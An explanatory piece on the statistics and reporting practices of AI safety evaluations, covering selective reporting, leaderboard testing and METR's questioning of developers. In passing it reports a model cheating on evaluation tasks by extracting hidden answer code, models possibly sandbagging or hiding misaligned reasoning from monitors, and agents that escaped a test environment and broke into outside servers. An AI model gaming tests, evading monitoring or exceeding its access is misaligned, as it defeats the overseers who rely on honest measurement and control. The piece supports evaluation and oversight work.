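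A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 2% success rate gives about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
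| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

At the highest plausible rate, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the developer did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean result therefore gives little reassurance about an attacker who can make that many attempts and tell when one has worked.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) partly defends safety benchmarks with the same arithmetic. AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough to detect harms that occur 1% of the time, because a model with that rate would get through all 520 without a harmful answer only 0.5% of the time. If the rate were 0.1%, the model would get through 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts, or nearly 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that developers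 need other kinds of evidence for the rarest harms, because no affordable benchmark is large enough to detect them.

A developer can sometimes learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, including queries that had produced only safe ones. They used the ten highest probabilities to measure how the highest values grew with the number of queries, then extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

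A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. That assumption would not hold if attackers learned from their failures. Still, readers learn more from such a forecast than from "no dangerous answers in 900 queries".

### When 200 attempts count as fewer

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but attempts on the same or similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the developer had spread its 200 attempts over 20 programs, with ten attempts on each. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, gives the effective number of attempts:

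$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per program, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a program, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With $\rho = 0.1$, the 200 attempts count as about 105, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to nearly 3%. With $\rho = 1$, they count as only 20, and the bound is 14%. All 200 attempts on a single program would be good evidence about that program but very weak evidence about any other.

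Readers also need to know what the developer counted. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses could have been bad, which is 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. The published figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how often a user would receive a bad response.

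Expert attempts at misuse are harder still to count. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has completed only one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial would mean starting again, either with another expert or without using what the first expert learned.

One trial can be strong evidence if the method is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by trying the method on a model they know has the ability. According to Kaur, they often build such models but almost never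 report how often the method succeeds on them.

### Averages, best scores and margins of error

When a model succeeds some of the time, the developer has to choose how to summarise the results. The mean is the average score over all attempts. A best-of-$k$ score counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. These can give very different impressions, as two invented models show:

| | Model A | Model B |
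|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Solves every task 20% of the time | Always solves a fifth of the tasks and never the rest |
| Mean score | 20% | 20% |
| Best of five | 67% | 20% |
| Solved five times out of five | 0.03% | 20% |

Model A is more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can retry, and a developer that published only mean scores would hide this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends considering both the best-of-$k$ score, as an optimistic bound on performance, and the share of tasks solved on every attempt, as a pessimistic bound. For dangerous capabilities, the optimistic bound is the worrying one. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

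Any of these scores needs an uncertainty interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ independent questions, each marked right or wrong:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 40% to 60%. If the model never succeeds, the standard error formula wrongly gives zero, and the rule of three is the right method to use instead.

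Related questions widen the interval. On one reading test, where many questions were about the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Repeating a test helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Ten runs of a 100-question test are therefore less informative than one run with 1,000 questions. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but more repeats can never remove more than two-thirds of it.

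A single run can be misleading on long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores on individual tasks vary far more. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can operate office software, a Gemini model scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 in three runs. Its average was 0.30, but an evaluator who dismissed the last run as a fluke would have reported 0.10.

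Small samples can also make safeguards look more reliable than they are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers to each prompt and found no unsafe answers for 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model. But three safe answers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% on that prompt.

### Publishing one result out of ten

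Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a score of 45% or more counts as dangerous. The developer tries ten set-ups with different prompts and harnesses, and the model's true score is 50% with each. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points, as the formula above suggests.

A single run has about a 16% chance of falling below 45%. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is

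$$1-(1-0.159)^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

The more set-ups the developer tries, the lower the lowest score is likely to be:

| Set-ups tried | Expected lowest score | Chance that at least one is below 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 46% | 40% |
| 5 | 44% | 58% |
| 10 | 42% | 82% |
| 20 | 41% | 97% |

A developer that tried ten set-ups and published only the lowest score would probably report that a dangerous model was safe, even though the score itself was genuine. This can happen without anyone intending it, because staff may look for a fault in the test if they see 57% but accept the result if they see 43%.

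Readers can allow for selection if they know how many set-ups the developer tried. A single score would have to be below about 37% to rule out a true score of 45% or more with a 5% risk of error, while the lowest of ten scores would have to be below about 32%.

This example is more extreme than many real cases because it assumes that the errors in the ten scores are independent. If all ten set-ups used the same 100 tasks, an unusually easy or hard selection would move every score in the same direction. If such shared errors made up half the variance, the expected lowest score would be nearly 45% instead of 42%.

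Real set-ups also differ in quality. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer should generally rely on the set-up that draws out the most capability, because an attacker would use it too. Luck also raises the highest score (to about 58% on average in this example), but an overestimate errs on the side of caution. Testing the chosen set-up again on fresh tasks would remove most of the bias.

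### How METR's estimates depended on the treatment of cheating

Scoring choices can affect a result more than luck does. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 50 fail. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 29% (20 out of 70) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating.

METR faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published the results for all three ways of counting:

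| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the cheating made METR distrust all three figures, and its tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours anyway. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

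When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's suspect attempts, it had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks. The best way to treat such attempts depends on the claim being checked. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do legitimate engineering work, but less sense for judging whether it could be a dangerous hacker, because finding a way to read hidden files is a relevant skill.

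A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure would be following METR's usual method correctly, but readers would not know that another method gave one over 20 times higher. Developers should report how many attempts they rescored or discarded, and what the result would have been without those changes.

### Five ways that results go missing

Selective reporting can take several forms, and each leaves different clues.

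| Form | What the developer does | Possible clue in published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped test | Leaves out a whole test | The test appeared in the developer's previous safety report |
| Dropped runs | Leaves out some attempts or set-ups | The number of attempts is odd, or differs between similar tests |
| Early stopping | Ends the test when the result looks good | The test is shorter than planned or than earlier versions |
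| Changed threshold | Moves the danger level after seeing the score | The threshold differs from the one in an earlier report or policy |
| Redaction | Withholds a result or detail openly | The report has a visible gap or a note |

When a developer leaves a test out of its report, outsiders can rarely find a score for it elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues collected published benchmark results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. If that party had kept its score private, the collection would have had no score for that pair.

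Even a small batch of unreported runs can matter. In the invented example, the careless developer published 200 failed attempts but left out 60 made with a better harness, 3 of which succeeded. Pooling the batches gives 3 successes in 260 attempts, or 1.2%, which still sounds low. But if the two harnesses were equally good, all three successes would fall in the smaller batch only about 1% of the time. The better harness probably made a real difference, so the relevant rate is the 5% from the unpublished batch, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The developer should have reported the batches separately.

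When a developer states how many attempts it left out but not their results, readers can work out the extremes. With $c$ successes in $n$ published attempts and $m$ missing ones, the overall success rate lies between

$$\frac{c}{n+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+m}{n+m}.$$

If the developer published 200 failed attempts and left out five others, the success rate is between 0% and 2.4%. If it left out 60, the rate could be as high as 23%.

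Stopping a test early gives a developer more than one chance to get a low score by luck. Suppose the same model has a true score of 50%, and the danger threshold is 45%. The developer checks the score after 50 of the 100 tasks, stops if it is below 45%, and otherwise finishes the test. This raises the chance of publishing a score below 45% from 16% to about 29%. Checking more often would raise it further.

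Changing the limit can change the conclusion even when the score stays the same. A model that scores 47% counts as dangerous if the limit is 45% and acceptable if it is 50%. A developer may have a good reason to move the limit, such as a new comparison with human experts, but readers should see the result against both the old and new limits. McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether developers registered in advance which results would have changed their conclusions.

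Redaction is usually less misleading than leaving a result out without saying so, because readers know that something is missing. If a developer blacks out a prompt, for example, readers can still see the success rate. Redaction becomes a problem when the developer withholds the result that its conclusion depends on, such as the success rate itself, because readers then have only the developer's interpretation.

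### Private testing in a public ranking

The best-documented case of large-scale private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there without having to publish all the scores. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google.

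To test whether a company could benefit from this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would gain several places, and in the first case the gain would be due entirely to chance.

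Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, disputed much of this. It argued that the scores for the identical copies differed by no more than their margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test several variants. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and this advantage shrinks as new votes arrive.

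Arena is right that the scores of the two identical models are statistically compatible, but that doesn't answer the main concern, because picking the highest score takes advantage of random differences. Its objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and Arena points out that the result depends on how much variation they assumed. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

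Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows private testing. Companies can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena sends them the results privately. But Arena won't stop testing a public model early once testing has begun. If a company releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

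This evidence supports only limited conclusions about safety tests. It shows that large developers compare many variants and publish few of the results, and that doing so can change a score. But Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of other companies' private variants, so they could not show that Meta or anyone else had published its luckiest result. The ranking also measures which answers people prefer, and companies want to score high on it, whereas in a dangerous capability evaluation they would be tempted to publish a low score. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) cite the study as a warning that similar problems might arise in safety testing in future, not as evidence that they already had.

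If a developer selected results this way, the error would probably last longer in a safety report than on Chatbot Arena, where new votes gradually correct a lucky score. The developer may never repeat a dangerous capability evaluation after release.

### Innocent reasons for gaps

Many missing results have ordinary explanations, and some results should be left out. Tests can have wrong answer keys, missing files or unreliable tools, and OpenAI considers these faults common enough that evaluators should routinely check for them. METR runs each task six times and often has to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. It also warns readers not to treat its published estimates as a complete record, because it lacks the staff to test every model and publishes only estimates it is confident in. In May 2026, its list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

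Results left out for an innocent reason can still mislead readers. For example, the six CVE-Bench tasks that OpenAI left out when it tested GPT-5.4 could have changed the model's score on the full set of 40 by up to 15 percentage points. If evaluators publish only the estimates they trust, readers will also see fewer results for models that are hard to measure, perhaps because those models cheat a lot.

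Exclusions are easier to trust when the developer chose the rule before seeing the results and applied it to successes and failures alike. The careless developer in the invented example fails this check because it suspected a scoring fault only in the batch that contained successes. If the fault was real, the developer could have fixed it and rescored all 260 attempts.

The simplest remedy is to publish counts that add up. The careless developer could have written: "We made 260 attempts. We excluded 60 that used a second harness, including three apparent successes, because we suspected a scoring fault. None of the other 200 succeeded." These three sentences reveal nothing useful to an attacker and show readers which attempts to ask about.

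## Questioning the developer and testing its answers

Reading a safety report carefully raises questions that usually only the developer can answer. Outsiders learn most if they ask the developer to confirm specific assumptions, then check its answers against internal documents and put the same questions to staff who haven't seen those answers. METR has been developing this method since 2025 in its work with several large developers, and has published enough detail for others to copy it.

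### From assumptions to interviews

METR's procedure has five main steps:

1. List the assumptions that a conclusion about the model depends on.
2. Ask the developer to confirm or deny each one, with a brief explanation. METR calls this list an assurance checklist.
3. Request documents and further details about the answers that matter most.
4. Interview employees one at a time, choosing people who haven't seen the company's answers.
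5. Publish the conclusion, with a statement of what the developer withheld.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify. An evaluator can get such claims by using a checklist. The careless developer in the invented example could defend its published sentence as literally true, even though it left out 60 attempts. If an evaluator asked it to confirm that the safety report included every attempt, it would have to admit the omission or say something false.

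Most of METR's own questions concern the model and its training, but the same approach works for the conduct of a test. An evaluator might ask the invented developer to confirm these statements:

| Statement to confirm or deny | Document to request | Whom to interview |
|---|---|---|
| The report includes every attempt at this test | A list of all runs, including abandoned ones | Everyone who used the test software |
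| Staff spent most of the two weeks on elicitation | Dated changes to the prompts and harness | The engineer who ran the test |
| No refusals count as failures | A sample of failed attempts | Whoever wrote the scoring rules |
| Nobody at the company got a better result with another set-up | Internal messages about the test | Colleagues outside the test team |

The last statement is the most useful because it covers work that the evaluator doesn't know about. In the invented example, it would lead them to the colleague with the better harness.

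### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 and its successor

METR introduced the checklist when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. METR relied on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities, its training, its tools and abilities, and the available elicitation methods. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers couldn't fully judge this for themselves because the public version left out some details and specific language from the checklist, as Lucas Sato of METR explained in a comment on LessWrong.

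METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances that November, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming. METR said that it had not independently verified the statements and assumed they were true. It did, however, have some evidence of its own that bore on them:

| OpenAI's assurance | Related evidence from METR's tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's Codex harness seemed to do worse than METR's own |
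| The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from training compute | The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | None reported |

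The evidence in the first three rows is consistent with OpenAI's answers but doesn't confirm them. METR acknowledged that even if the model had deliberately underperformed, it might not have found direct evidence of this. The last assurance concerns how OpenAI used the model internally, so METR could not have checked it by testing the model.

The schedule also left little time to follow up on doubtful answers. METR sent the checklist on November 5, received answers to the most critical parts on November 10, and gave OpenAI a draft of its findings on November 14. In between, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint METR was testing, and an evaluator that has to rerun its tests has even less time for follow-up.

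### How Anthropic's answer on training pressure changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best example of what questioning can achieve. Anthropic had written a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft that included the passages it planned to redact.

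METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny about ten assumptions, some with several parts. They included these:

- Anthropic had not trained or altered the model to silently reduce a relevant capability.
- Nobody had observed the model playing dumb at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
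- The model had no known capabilities that depended on tools, settings or elicitation methods METR lacked.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.

METR added a general assumption that Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's abilities. It also asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

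The assumption about penalties matters because developers monitor what a model writes while it works through a problem. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to misbehave without writing about it. METR calls this kind of influence "training pressure". It would weaken one of the main arguments in Anthropic's report, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

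Anthropic first indicated in its checklist answers that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. METR asked for details on this and four other topics. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later said its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since the people who fill in a checklist may not know what every training team has done.

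This error would have been very hard to find by testing the model. It came to light because METR asked a good question and Anthropic's staff did the search and reported a result that weakened their own case. A developer less willing to look could have repeated its first answer. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

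METR's fourth step was the least developed. Anthropic asked in its internal chat for volunteers who knew the subject, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not substantially contradict the company's answers.

One interview is unlikely to uncover something that few people know. If one in ten relevant employees knows about an omitted batch of results and would mention it if asked, interviewing one employee at random would reveal it 10% of the time, and interviewing 15 would reveal it about 79% of the time ($1-0.9^{15} \approx 0.79$). The odds are worse if the people who know don't volunteer to be interviewed, so it was important that METR could also approach employees who hadn't volunteered.

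METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, though it thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of the supporting arguments. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

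### A missing survey answer

METR's next reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but considered several supporting claims weak. In May, it published a review of a different section, in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

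The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It had already disclosed that five of the 16 participants initially answered differently and that staff then followed up with them. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

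When METR asked for more information, Anthropic shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who said no, on the grounds that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

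The miscount affected only one response, and METR had larger objections to the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. All 16 people could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%, which would hardly be reassuring.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
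- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

If some staff misread the question, others may have misread it and chosen "Unlikely", but Anthropic did not check for this. The careless developer made a similar mistake when it questioned only its successes.

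METR concluded that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had credibly reported that it had done so in the months since its release. METR's March review also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use doesn't exist yet when a developer decides whether to release a model. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had needed to rely only on what Anthropic first presented.

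METR published two versions of the May review, one covering the original report and one that allowed for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Readers could therefore see the miscount, which they would have missed with only the second version.

### The same questions for four companies

In February and March 2026, METR also tried the method on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about those models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details it could use in the public report.

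METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies' internal systems, including models that no outsider could have tested through a public interface. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could make one very hard to stop.

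Asking several companies the same questions also makes a vague answer from one easier to notice when another answers precisely. METR chose not to make much public use of this and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

A questionnaire also becomes more useful when a developer answers it again, because an evaluator can concentrate on the answers that have changed and ask why. The evaluator can also ask about answers that haven't changed but probably should have, for example because the developer now relies far more on AI to write its code. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from the pilot.

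### Deeper access and more redactions

METR's work with Anthropic expanded later in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment and workspace.

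METR was assessing how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. This was a much better basis for testing the company's answers than the single interview in 2025.

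METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

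METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't check the reasoning that connects the hidden evidence to the conclusions, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

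The public evidence alone is less conclusive. METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark index that progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That is probably right, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

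Access to private documents also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

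The public statement was true of the central estimate, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. This mattered because the company was using the factor of two as a guide to whether it had reached an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

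### Anthropic's use of Claude to look for omissions

Anthropic also tried using its Claude Mythos 5 model to check the August report. It gave a copy of the model access to internal chat channels, documents and the company's code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes.

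The resulting review described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account.

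The review also showed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment. Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair. It said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it released the report anyway.

A model has advantages over a visiting evaluator in finding omissions. It can search far more internal material in half an hour than the evaluator could read in weeks, and the company doesn't have to show that material to an outsider. In the invented example, a model with access to the team's messages might quickly find the discussion of the 60 discarded attempts.

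The main weakness is that Anthropic made the model, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. The review included an acknowledgment of the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models. A misaligned model might also hide evidence about itself. The unwelcome criticism in the review is some reason to take it seriously, but readers can't tell what the model missed. An independent evaluator could address part of the problem by writing the instructions, confirming what the model could access, and receiving its full output directly.

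Searching a company's internal systems may also reveal problems that nobody there knows about. The August report disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had not applied its bioweapon filters to conversations with outside contractors who rated its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic admitted that its February report had not considered the platforms these contractors used as a source of risk. If an evaluator had asked in February whether the filters covered all use of the model, Anthropic's staff might honestly have given the wrong answer. But someone searching the company's code might have noticed the setting.

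### Employees as a source, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can contradict a company's answers with facts that no document records. An engineer may remember, for example, that the team stopped a test early because the deadline was close. METR's interviews are one way to hear from such people. METR also asked Anthropic in 2025 whether any employee had raised a formal complaint about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy in relation to sabotage risks. That answer covers only complaints that reached the company, and some employees may prefer to say nothing.

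How freely employees will speak depends partly on what happens to colleagues who do. On October 1, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three denied wrongdoing in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

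OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials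 before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The researchers may have shared something that OpenAI had good reason to protect, and a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to pass on. But OpenAI hasn't given enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the breach was serious or whether the company would have treated other staff the same way.

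The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff less useful as sources, even if OpenAI's version of events is entirely correct. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as worried that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An employee who has seen people lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator may give that evaluator only short, safe answers, and the evaluator could mistake this caution for agreement with the company.

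Developers could reduce this problem by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules. Evaluators could ask to see the rules before the interviews and hold the interviews without a manager present. Some whistleblowers also have legal protection, but it doesn't cover every conversation an evaluator might want to have.

### What the terms of access allow

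METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies have given it access and tokens. Its work with them usually requires a confidentiality agreement, and the companies have had varying degrees of control over what it published:

| Assessment | Basis | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Internal documents, checklist answers, one interview | Review before publication; Anthropic made no changes |
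| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Model access, checklist answers | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve |
| Anthropic's research automation section, May 2026 | Written answers, survey questions | Anthropic could redact or veto; it made no redactions |
| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report |
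| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto; it made no redactions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

An evaluator's access does not always increase from one assessment to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's report. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic expanded METR's access. A review with METR's name on it may therefore not have involved testing the developer's answers.

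Evaluators can reasonably accept confidentiality in exchange for much of this evidence. Anthropic would not have shared details of its training methods if METR could have passed them to competitors, and METR thinks developers are sensible to check a draft for secrets. In several cases, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions.

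A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. METR's account of the four-company pilot suggests that evaluators may be cautious even without a veto. METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It was fairly selective about which redactions it objected to, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Few evaluators disclose this kind of influence, and METR's disclosure helps readers interpret its findings.

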